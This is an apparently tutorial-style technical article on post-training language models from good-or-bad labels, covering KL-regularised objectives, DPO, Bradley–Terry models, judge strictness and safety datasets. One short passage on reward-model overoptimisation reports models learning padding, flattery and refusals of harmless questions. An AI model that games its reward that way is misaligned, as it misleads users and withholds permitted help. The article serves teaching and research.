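# Aligning language models with good-or-bad labels on whole answers

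## How a language model is trained on judgements of its answers

A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model writes by drawing one token after another according to these probabilities. Developers first train it to predict text in very large collections of documents. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions well or to refuse dangerous requests. Developers change that in a later phase called post-training. Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, is the part of post-training that brings the model's answers into line with what people want from them.

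Much of this work relies on a person, or another model standing in for one, to read answers and judge them. The simplest judgement labels the whole answer good or bad, either overall or on a single attribute such as harmlessness or truthfulness. The label does not show which of the several hundred tokens in the answer were responsible for it. To train on such labels, developers need a mathematical link between a judgement of the whole answer and the probabilities that the model gives to single tokens. This link usually comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions.

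### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour in terms of states, actions and rewards. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to writing an answer. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token from a fixed vocabulary. The new state is the old text with that token added, so nothing is random once the model has chosen. The process stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

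The policy, π, is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. Here, the policy is the language model. A trajectory is the sequence of tokens that make up the model's complete answer. In agent tasks, where a model also runs programs or searches the web, the trajectory is the whole sequence of actions. The probability π(y|x) of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. The logarithm of π(y|x) is therefore a sum with one term per token, so training can use a judgement of the whole answer to adjust the probability of each token.

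### One reward at the end

In textbook problems, a reward follows every action. For example, Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, describes a program that balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for each step the pole stays up. The equivalent for writing would be a token-level reward, which gives each token a number so that the sum is the quality of the answer. With language models, however, someone usually judges only the finished text, which is equivalent to giving the last token the whole reward and every other token zero. The whole answer can also be treated as a single action with a single reward, and most of the formulas below do this.

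The traditional reason for not collecting rewards for single tokens is cost. Nikulkov (2026) argues in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that people cannot mark up answers by hand fast enough to keep up with the volume of data now used in training, and that most tokens in a typical answer are filler with little effect on its quality.

Annotation time now looks like a weaker reason to label whole answers rather than individual tokens. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets an annotator replace the first unsuitable token in an answer and have the model continue from there. In a small trial, with three annotators and 21 prompts asking for image descriptions, the median time per prompt was 330 seconds with the tool, 336 for ranking four finished answers and 681 for editing an answer by hand. In regular use, annotators have made about 388,000 token-level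 corrections with the tool over nearly 23,000 hours of work. The time savings depend on answers containing few errors, and Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on the corrections improves a model.

The harder problem is that people have no agreed way to value a single word. When four annotators independently corrected the same answers with this tool, any two of them marked the same token as the first mistake only 31% of the time, and came within four tokens of each other 44% of the time. Random choice would have produced an exact match in 0.2% of cases, so readers do share some sense of where a text goes wrong. But these annotators only had to find the first mistake, which is a much less demanding task than scoring every token.

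Some errors can be traced to a single token. Nikulkov gives the example of a model that lists the Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 where 8 belongs. When an answer is condescending throughout, no single token is at fault. One can still define a token's value as the change it makes to the expected final score, and these changes add up to the score of the whole answer. But the expected score depends on which model writes the rest of the answer. A careless opening lowers it slightly if a strong model continues the text and a lot if a weak one does, so the same token in the same place can have different values.

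### Reward, minus a penalty for drifting

Suppose each finished answer has one reward r(x,y). The reward may be a label turned into a number, the output of a program that checks answers, or the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. Simply maximising the average reward works badly because a reward model only approximates what people want, and training a policy to score well pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates. Lambert lists some familiar results: padded answers, flattery, and refusals of harmless questions such as how to kill a Linux process.

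The standard remedy keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and charges the policy for moving away from it. Training then aims to maximise

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. The KL weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, while a small β lets it move further away to increase reward.

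This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short enough to give here, following Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into

−β · average of log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ) ].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression under π(y|x) were a probability distribution. It is not one, because over all possible answers its values add up to some number Z(x) other than one. Dividing by Z(x) repairs the fault and leaves a constant behind:

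objective = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), where π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so π_opt is the unique best policy. It assigns each answer the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

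The constant β · log Z(x) deserves a name, since it returns throughout the subject. Call it the prompt baseline V(x). It depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and it is the highest value that the objective can reach on that prompt. Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives

β · log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = r(x,y) − V(x).

The logarithm on the left, called the log-ratio, measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. At the optimum, β times the log-ratio equals the reward plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Researchers can therefore compute a reward from any trained policy by comparing it with its reference model, so they call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward.

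V(x) is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 strings of a hundred tokens. Much of the work in designing training methods goes into avoiding that sum or estimating it with little computation.

Researchers still use this objective. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula and optimum in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They note that some recent methods for mathematics and code omit the KL penalty to allow larger changes, though the optimum can degenerate without it.

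### An example with a reward of 0 or 1

A label fits this scheme most simply if a good answer earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. Let p be the probability that the reference model answers a given prompt well. The good answers, with total probability p, each gain a factor e^(1/β), while the bad ones keep a factor of 1. Hence Z(x) = 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), and the optimal policy answers well with probability

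p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

Take a prompt on which the reference model succeeds one time in five, so that p = 0.2.

| β | Probability of a good answer at the optimum | Each good answer becomes more probable by a factor of | Each bad answer's probability shrinks to | V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.02 | 74% of its old value | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 3.24 | 44% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 4.66 | 9% | 0.62 |

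With β = 1, the implicit reward is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for a good answer and −0.30 for a bad one. The gap between them is 1, as expected.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every good answer by the same factor. If the reference model gives one good answer three times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, because a 0/1 reward does not distinguish between good answers. If p is 0 or 1, every answer to the prompt has the same label, and the optimal policy is the reference model itself.

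The effect of β also depends on how often the reference model already succeeds. Dymetman computes the β needed to reach 90% good answers. A reference model that succeeds 10% of the time needs β = 0.23, and one that succeeds half the time needs β = 0.45. A model already at 90% needs no training. Two experiments with the same β but different reference models therefore have different targets, which makes their results hard to compare.

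The formula for the optimum describes the best of all possible probability distributions, which an actual network may be unable to represent. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible three-token sequences, of which nine were good because their first and last tokens matched. The policy could look back only one token, so it could not represent this rule. As β fell, the policy concentrated on a few sequences instead of keeping a faithful mixture of the nine good ones. Three sequences held 97% of the probability at β = 0.2, and a single one did at β = 0.1. The example does not show how much this affects large language models, but it does show that a very small β can reduce variety, even though the penalty is partly meant to preserve it.

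### Learning from preference pairs

Historically most human feedback has taken the form of comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and records which is better, and the result is a preference pair. To get from pairs to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal from the statistics of paired comparisons. It holds that the annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

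σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the better answer wins, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. (How a single good-or-bad label arises needs a model of its own.)

The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two more stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Then they repeatedly sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model and adjust the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do without the separate reward model and this loop. Its method, DPO, takes three steps.

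First, turn the relation between reward and log-ratio around, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + V(x).

Next, insert this into the Bradley–Terry model for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so V(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. The sum over 10^500 strings has gone. Finally, choose the policy that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

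−log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

averaged over the dataset. Every quantity in this loss is a probability that the two models compute directly. Because each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, Rafailov and colleagues could go on, in the 2024 paper, to read DPO as a value function over partial answers.

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the implicit reward currently ranks a pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. A weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it also improves when both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows a training run, on a model with about a billion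 parameters, in which the gap widens while the preferred answers tend to lose probability.

### Offline training

DPO is an offline method. It learns from a fixed dataset, without sampling or judging new answers from the policy during training. The classical recipe is online, so the policy keeps generating new answers and receives a score for each. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *KTO* that slow text generation is a main reason online training takes so long, and that the process is often unstable. Developers can inspect an offline dataset before using it and reuse it for many training runs.

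Methods that train on a fixed dataset get no new judgements to correct the policy during training. If training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the dataset, no judgement exists to show whether those answers are good. These methods depend heavily on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the kinds of answers a good policy would give. The DPO recipe therefore begins by sampling both answers of each pair from the reference model. When the data come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between that model and the data.

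Practice has shifted between the two approaches. According to Lambert, DPO dominated openly released models in 2024, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check became prominent in 2025, and training on long agent tasks followed in 2026. Offline training is still attractive when people judge the answers, because they cannot score new answers as fast as a program can.

Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that preferences between pairs of answers are scarce and expensive to collect, whereas labels marking single answers as desirable or undesirable are cheaper and more abundant. But DPO needs two answers to the same prompt to cancel V(x). With a label on a single answer, there is nothing to subtract, so V(x) stays in the equation.

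## What a good-or-bad label says

To train on single labels, developers need a rule that connects an answer's reward, or quality, to how often a judge calls it good. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) define this formally in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. When a trajectory ends, the learner receives one label, 1 for good or 0 for bad. The label is drawn at random, and the probability of a 1 depends on the trajectory and is unknown to the learner.

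The odds depend on the whole trajectory, so the value of one step can depend on all the others. In Chatterji and colleagues' example of a robot folding clothes, it is easy to see whether the clothes ended up folded but hard to say how valuable each arm movement was.

### Labels compared with other feedback

| Feedback | What the judge supplies | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
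| Label | Good or bad, for one answer | On which side of the judge's line the answer falls | How far from the line it is, and which part put it there |
| Preference pair | The better of two answers to one prompt | Their order | Whether either is good, and by how much one wins |
| Numerical score | A number for one answer | A position on this judge's scale | Whether other judges use the scale in the same way |
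| Several-level grade | One of K ordered levels | A rough position | Differences within a level, and the distance between levels |
| Step labels | Good or bad, for each step | Where the answer goes wrong | Whether the steps add up to a good whole |

A good-or-bad label shows whether an answer met some standard. A preference between two answers doesn't show this, because two poor answers and two excellent ones can produce the same record. In this respect the label is a stronger form of feedback than a preference, although Chatterji and colleagues call it weaker.

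Grades keep more detail than good-or-bad labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) extends the once-per-trajectory label to K levels, numbered 0 to K − 1. Each level i has its own weight vector w_i, and a trajectory with features φ receives level i with probability proportional to e^(w_i·φ). With K = 2, this is the logistic model that Chatterji and colleagues use for labels. The reward is the expected level, which treats the levels as evenly spaced, so an answer that always earns a 2 counts the same as one that earns 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Elahi and colleagues tested the method only in simulated grid worlds.

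Judges may also fail to use the levels in order. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the grades that language models gave on nine questions about hostile text. On three of them, including the one about violence, the fitted boundaries between grades were out of order, even though the language models agreed well with one another about violence. Merging adjacent grades can fix a mild case, and merging them until only two remain produces a good-or-bad label.

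Labeling each step shows where an answer goes wrong, which a single label on the whole answer does not. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe two difficulties with step labels in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Someone has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and a model trained to perfect each step can produce a worse answer overall.

People seem to compare answers more consistently than they rate them. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), annotators agreed on 57.3% of comparisons and on 44.2% of absolute scores from 1 to 5. Agreement on comparisons was still poor, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. It rose to 73.2% in a second round, to which the researchers invited only the 8% of annotators who did best on a tutorial.

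Judging answers one at a time may not measure the same thing as judging them in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' ratings of the same answers under both methods and found them inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because seeing a second answer draws attention to different qualities.

### Three models of where a label comes from

**A noisy threshold.** The judge forms an impression of the answer's score s, with some random error, and says "good" if the impression exceeds a threshold c. If the error follows a logistic distribution, then

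P(good) = σ(s − c).

The judge labels an answer exactly at the threshold "good" half the time. The probability of a "good" label follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold in place of the second answer, as if the judge compared every answer with an imaginary one that is just good enough. An answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, which suits an attribute such as helpfulness.

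The label can be a conjunction, meaning that the answer is good only if every step is right. This is true of mathematical proofs and roughly true of harmlessness, since one dangerous paragraph makes the whole answer bad. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, P(good) is their product. Twenty steps that are each right 95% of the time give a good answer only 36% of the time.

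Under this model, a "good" label means that all twenty steps were correct, while a "bad" label means only that at least one was wrong. A "bad" label raises the probability that any particular step was wrong from 5% to about 8%, so training that lowers the probability of every token in a bad answer will mostly lower the probability of correct steps.

Some labels come from a deterministic check, such as a unit test, which runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The same code gets the same verdict every time, so P(good) is either 0 or 1, and the only randomness is in what the model writes. The errors are systematic, because a program that fails only on untested inputs passes every time. The logistic formula fits such labels badly because σ never reaches 0 or 1. Scores fitted to them grow in magnitude without limit unless something, such as a KL penalty, limits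 them.

With one label per answer, developers can find it hard to tell a noisy judge from one who follows a strict rule they do not know. Asking the judge to label the same answer again helps, since only a noisy judge will sometimes change the verdict.

### Strict and lenient judges

In the threshold model, the probability of a "good" label depends only on s − c, the answer's score minus the judge's threshold. Raising every score and the threshold by one unit therefore does not change the label probabilities. As a result, a large share of good labels could come from good answers or from a lenient judge, and it is impossible to tell which from that judge's labels alone, however many there are.

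The same problem affects the prompt baseline V(x). At the optimum the reward equals β times the log-ratio plus V(x), so if the reward is the score,

P(good) = σ( β · log-ratio + V(x) − c ).

V(x) and c appear only as a difference. If people also hold a medical answer to a higher standard than a limerick, c varies with the prompt too, and the two combine into one unknown per prompt. Both cancel in a preference pair from a single judge.

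Researchers in educational testing have long separated these quantities by having several raters mark the same work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies their method, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries. The logarithm of the odds of one grade against the grade just below it equals

quality − severity of the rater − severity of the attribute − difficulty of that step up.

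With only two grades, there is one step, from bad to good, and the last three terms add up to the threshold c. When raters label some of the same answers, their labels show how much stricter one rater is than another. The zero point of the scale is still a convention.

Differences in strictness can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. All twelve still correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant shift in scores doesn't change a correlation. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models spread over 15 to 33% of it.

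A judge model's strictness can also change without notice. Replacing one model with its next version lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points. If a developer used such a judge to label answers, the share labeled good would fall sharply even though the answers had not changed.

### Cutting a score at a threshold

Many datasets contain scores or pairs, which developers convert to labels. The simplest method is to label every answer above some score good and the rest bad. If the cutoff on a ten-point scale is between 5 and 6, a 6 gets the same label as a 10 and the opposite label from a 5, even though the difference between a 5 and a 6 may be noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme scores more weight in training, which recovers some of the lost information.

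The cut also makes a label depend partly on who gives the rating. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. With a cut at 3, one annotator would label a typical item bad and another would label it good. Some annotators gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and others as much as 81% of the time.

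Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and found that 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from one of the stricter models. Subtracting the model's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced these wrongful fails to 10% of essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. Correcting for strictness clearly helps, but it does not make a mediocre judge good. About a quarter of the labels still disagreed with the human scores, which came from practice websites and contain errors of their own.

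### Splitting a pair

The other conversion is to mark the preferred answer in a preference pair good and the rejected one bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in most of their experiments and called the assumption behind it naive.

Suppose an answer A has score −1 and the judge's threshold is 0. Judged alone, A would earn a "good" σ(−1) = 27% of the time. After splitting, its label depends on the other answer in the pair:

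| Score of the other answer | A wins and is marked good |
|---|---|
| −3 | 88% |
| −1 | 50% |
| 0 | 27% |
| +1 | 12% |

The split gives the right frequency only when the other answer scores exactly at the threshold. In effect, it treats the other answer in each pair as the threshold. It also always labels one answer in a pair good and the other bad. If the other answer scores −3, a judge who looked at the two separately would call both bad about 70% of the time, and A good and the other bad only 26% of the time.

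Real safety data show the same fault on a large scale. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check 92,840 pairs from two public datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators picked the safer of two answers and often neither was safe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, and many had lost only because they were less helpful. Only 11.8% of all pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. The exact percentages depend on how strict GPT-4o-mini is, but splitting the pairs into good and bad answers would have mislabelled at least one answer in most of them.

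The conversion is unnecessary for PKU-SafeRLHF because the dataset has separate safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with three levels of severity, alongside its 166,800 preferences (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *PKU-SafeRLHF*).

Splitting does less harm when developers only want to rank answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that a classifier trained on split pairs learns the probability that an answer wins against a random opponent. Better answers win more often, so the classifier ranks answers correctly if they all face the same pool of opponents. But if each answer faces only other answers to the same prompt, a mediocre answer will look excellent when most answers to that prompt are bad.

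Sun and colleagues compared such classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. Each trained model picked the answer it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally picked better answers, and the Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than about 10% of the preferences were wrong. A split dataset can therefore be good enough for choosing among answers but useless for deciding whether the chosen answer is safe.

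### Binary reward labelling

In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to convert pairs into labels with as little loss as possible. They looked for the rewards on single steps, each between −1 and +1, that best explain a set of recorded preferences. The fit improves as the preferred trajectory's total reward rises further above the rejected one's. So if no step occurs in more than one trajectory, the best solution gives +1 to every step of each preferred trajectory and −1 to every step of each rejected one. Any offline reinforcement learning algorithm that expects ordinary rewards can then use the data.

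"Little loss" here means that no other bounded rewards would fit the recorded choices better. The labels do not recover the true rewards. They are the same whether a trajectory wins narrowly or by a wide margin, and the better of two bad trajectories still gets +1 throughout.

The experiments used simulated walking and hopping robots. Xu and colleagues cut the robots' recorded movements into clips of 20 steps and generated preferences from the known rewards. Over nine datasets, training on the ±1 labels scored a total of 587, compared with 506 for first fitting a reward model to the preferences and 765 for training on the true rewards. Training on the labels scored higher than the reward-model method on seven of the nine datasets.

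When the trajectories are a language model's answers, answers to the same prompt often begin with the same words, so the same step can receive both +1 and −1. These average to zero, which is reasonable because a shared opening cannot be the reason one answer won. Differences in length are a more serious problem. The robots' clips were equally long, but a winning answer of 300 tokens would receive three times the reward of a winning answer of 100, which encourages padding.

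Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a related test on language models, with a reward of +1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones. The results matched DPO's on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

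## From labels per attribute to a preference problem

Two labels can be converted exactly into one preference, so developers who have only labels can use DPO and other methods designed for preference pairs. The opposite conversion, splitting a preference pair into one good and one bad answer, introduces errors.

### The formal problem

Suppose developers care about several attributes, numbered k = 1 to K. For each attribute they have a fixed dataset

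D_k = { (x_i, y_i, z_i) },

in which x_i is a prompt, y_i is a complete answer, and z_i is 1 if a judge labelled the answer good on attribute k and 0 if bad. Nobody has scored single tokens, and nobody will judge new answers during training. Behind the labels lies an unknown score s_k(x,y), the answer's quality on that attribute. The task is to use D_k to find the policy that maximises

average of s_k(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

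This objective concerns only whole answers, so developers can define the target without a token-level reward. If there is more than one attribute, they must also decide how much each one counts.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, pose a very similar problem for control tasks such as steering a robot. In their dataset, a judge records which of two trajectory segments is better in terms of reward, and each segment has its own safety label, +1 or −1. The true reward and the true cost of unsafe behaviour are unknown. Another robotics paper, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), learns offline from good-or-bad labels on single segments, without comparisons.

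*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trains on triplets of prompt, answer and feedback. *BSO* (2026) starts from pairs ranked for helpfulness, in which each answer also has an independent safe-or-unsafe label. Other papers keep the attributes separate. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) uses one dataset for each of the three qualities in its title. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes a fixed dataset in which every pair of answers has K recorded comparisons, one per objective. Pairing the labels in the datasets D_k produces a similar dataset, except that two answers may be comparable on only some of the attributes.

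*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) defines two separate types of feedback for control tasks: ratings of a whole trajectory as good, average or bad, and comparisons on attributes such as speed and posture. D_k combines the two.

### Datasets with separate attributes

| Dataset | Attributes | Judgement | Step needed to obtain D_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Safety label on each answer, plus comparisons on both attributes | None for harmlessness |
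| BeaverTails | 14 categories of harm | Present or absent, for each category | None |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Scores from 1 to 5, by a language model | Cut each score at a threshold |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Scores from 0 to 4, by people | Cut each score at a threshold |
| QA-Feedback | Relevance, factuality, completeness | Errors marked within the answer | Call an answer good if it has no marked error |

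The safety datasets fit the problem directly. PKU-SafeRLHF has only comparisons for helpfulness, and *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses them alongside the comparisons for harmlessness. The scored datasets need a cutoff, and for some attributes, such as verbosity, neither a high nor a low score is always better, because the right length depends on the request. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) notes that the attribute scores in HelpSteer's successor are used as numerical targets for a model to predict, which avoids the cutoff. QA-Feedback, which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses to train on several objectives, has errors marked separately for each attribute.

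Labels can be converted into preferences only when the answers share a prompt. PKU-SafeRLHF has two answers to each prompt and UltraFeedback has four.

### Two labels make one preference

Let two answers A and B to one prompt have scores a and b, and let c be the judge's threshold for that prompt. Under the noisy-threshold model, the judge calls A good with probability

σ(a − c) = e^(a−c) / (1 + e^(a−c)),

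and bad with probability 1 / (1 + e^(a−c)). If the judge labels the two answers independently, the probabilities multiply:

P(A good, B bad) = e^(a−c) / N

P(A bad, B good) = e^(b−c) / N

where N = (1 + e^(a−c)) · (1 + e^(b−c)).

Now keep only the cases in which the labels differ. The probability that A is the good one is

e^(a−c) / ( e^(a−c) + e^(b−c) ) = e^a / ( e^a + e^b ) = σ(a − b).

N cancels first, and then the threshold does. What remains is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

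*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits this result to Andrich, who in 1978 considered two candidates sitting the same test. If exactly one of them passes, the difficulty of the test has no bearing on which one it was. Here, the prompt corresponds to the test and the two answers to the candidates. Epidemiologists condition in the same way when they compare matched patients with and without a disease.

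If two answers have scores of −1 and −2 and the threshold is 0, the judge calls the better answer good 27% of the time and the worse one 12% of the time. In 23.7% of draws only the better answer gets a good label, and in 8.7% only the worse one does. The labels therefore differ in 32% of draws, and the better answer is the good one in 73% of those, which equals σ(1). The other 68% of draws yield no pair.

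A stricter or more lenient judge changes how many pairs there are, but not how often the better answer wins:

| Threshold c | Both good | Both bad | Labels differ | Better answer is the good one, when labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 23% | 23% | 53% | 73% |
| 0 | 3% | 64% | 32% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 73% |

A discordant pair can now go into the DPO loss, with the good answer as preferred and the bad answer as rejected. The prompt baseline V(x) cancels as before, and so does c. When two answers have the same label, developers can still order them by a second attribute, as *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) does with the helpfulness of two safe answers.

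Training on these pairs aims at higher scores, which is not the same as aiming at more good labels. With a threshold of 0, answers scoring 5 and 8 both pass more than 99% of the time. The objective nevertheless values the three points between them as much as the three points between −1.5 and 1.5, which raise the pass rate from 18% to 82%. That may suit helpfulness. For harmlessness, developers may prefer the 0/1 reward, under which an answer gains almost nothing once it is safely over the line. (Discordant pairs provide little evidence about such high scores anyway, since answers scoring 5 and 8 get different labels in only 0.7% of draws.)

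When a prompt has more than two labelled answers, we have to choose which pairs to form. If one of four answers is good, there are three discordant pairs, but all of them contain the same good answer, so one lucky label would count three times. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, solve the equivalent problem for exams, where the goal is to estimate how hard each question is without knowing each student's ability. They randomly divide each student's responses into pairs that do not overlap, discard pairs with equal results, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the rest. No response occurs twice, so the comparisons are independent. Yang and Ma prove that the error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the range of abilities and difficulties. Repeating the random division and averaging the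 estimates improves accuracy in practice.

Language data are harder than exam data in one respect, because an answer usually belongs to one prompt and has only one label, whereas many students respond to each exam question. Estimating the answer's score therefore depends on how well the model generalises from similar answers.

### The premises

A good policy follows from this argument if five premises hold:

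1. The judge follows the noisy-threshold model.
2. The judge labels the two answers independently and applies the same threshold to both.
3. Prompts have both good and bad answers in the dataset.
4. The dataset has good coverage.
5. The label reflects only its own attribute.

The judge's noise need not be logistic for discordant pairs, in which one answer is labeled good and the other bad, to follow Bradley–Terry. If the two labels are independent, the odds that A rather than B is the one labeled good equal A's odds of a good label divided by B's. Bradley–Terry therefore holds for any shape of noise if an answer's score is defined as the logarithm of its odds of a good label.

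The threshold model adds the assumption that a stricter standard lowers these log-odds by the same amount for every answer to a prompt. With normally distributed errors, this is only roughly true. For scores of −1 and −2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the better answer wins 89% of discordant pairs at a threshold of 0 and 83% at −1.5. Hamilton and colleagues note that the logistic and normal versions of the paired-comparison model usually give very similar fits.

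### Labels without noise

The reduction fails when the labels come from a deterministic check, such as a unit test, because the best-fitting score difference between a good and a bad answer is then infinite.

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(g), where g is the gap in implicit reward between the good and the bad answer. The loss has no minimum and keeps falling as g grows, from 0.31 at g = 1 to 0.05 at g = 3 and 0.002 at g = 6. Since g is β times a difference of log-ratios, a larger β lets the policy reach a given loss with a smaller change, but it does not set a point at which training should stop. With β = 0.5, reaching g = 6 multiplies the odds of the good answer over the bad one by e^12, or about 163,000. The correct optimum for a 0/1 reward has a gap of exactly 1, which multiplies those odds by e^2, or about 7.4. The derivation still includes the KL penalty, but the penalty no longer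 keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite scores: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second must have beaten some item in the first. Deterministic labels violate this condition because no bad answer beats a good one. Ordinary text datasets usually violate it too, even with a noisy judge. If each answer has only one label, an answer labeled good never loses. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training and the network cannot easily give very different probabilities to similar answers with opposite labels.

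Random labelling errors also make the best-fitting gap finite, but the gap then measures the labeller's reliability rather than the difference in quality. If a labeller mislabels 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, the best-fitting gap between any good and any bad answer is 2 · log(0.95/0.05) = 5.9. At a 10% error rate it is 4.4.

Developers may want a model never to give unsafe answers. *BSO* makes this an explicit choice by subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. At the optimum, this multiplies the answer's weight by e^(−C/β), which approaches zero as C grows. Among safe answers, β still controls how strongly the policy favours the more helpful ones. Fitting deterministic labels with DPO also pushes the probability of unsafe answers towards zero, but how close it gets depends on how long training runs.

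### One judge, one threshold

If different judges label the two answers, their thresholds do not cancel. The probability that A is the good one becomes

σ( a − b − (c_A − c_B) ).

Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's judge has a threshold of −1 and B's has a threshold of 1. A then wins 88% of discordant pairs. If developers assign the two judges at random, the errors mostly cancel. When the answers score −1 and −2, the better one wins about 70% of discordant pairs instead of 73%. Systematic assignment does more damage. If a lenient judge labelled one model's answers and a strict judge labelled another's, training would push the policy towards the first model's style.

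The remedy is to have one judge label all the answers to a prompt. Differences in strictness between judges then don't matter, and neither does a judge's mood while labeling the answers, if it affects them all equally.

It is harder to keep one answer's label independent of the other answer's score. A judge who sees two answers side by side may call a mediocre one good because the other is terrible. Showing the answers on different days reduces this effect but gives the judge's standard more time to shift. Mixing the answers to many prompts within one session is a reasonable compromise.

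### Prompts with only good or only bad answers

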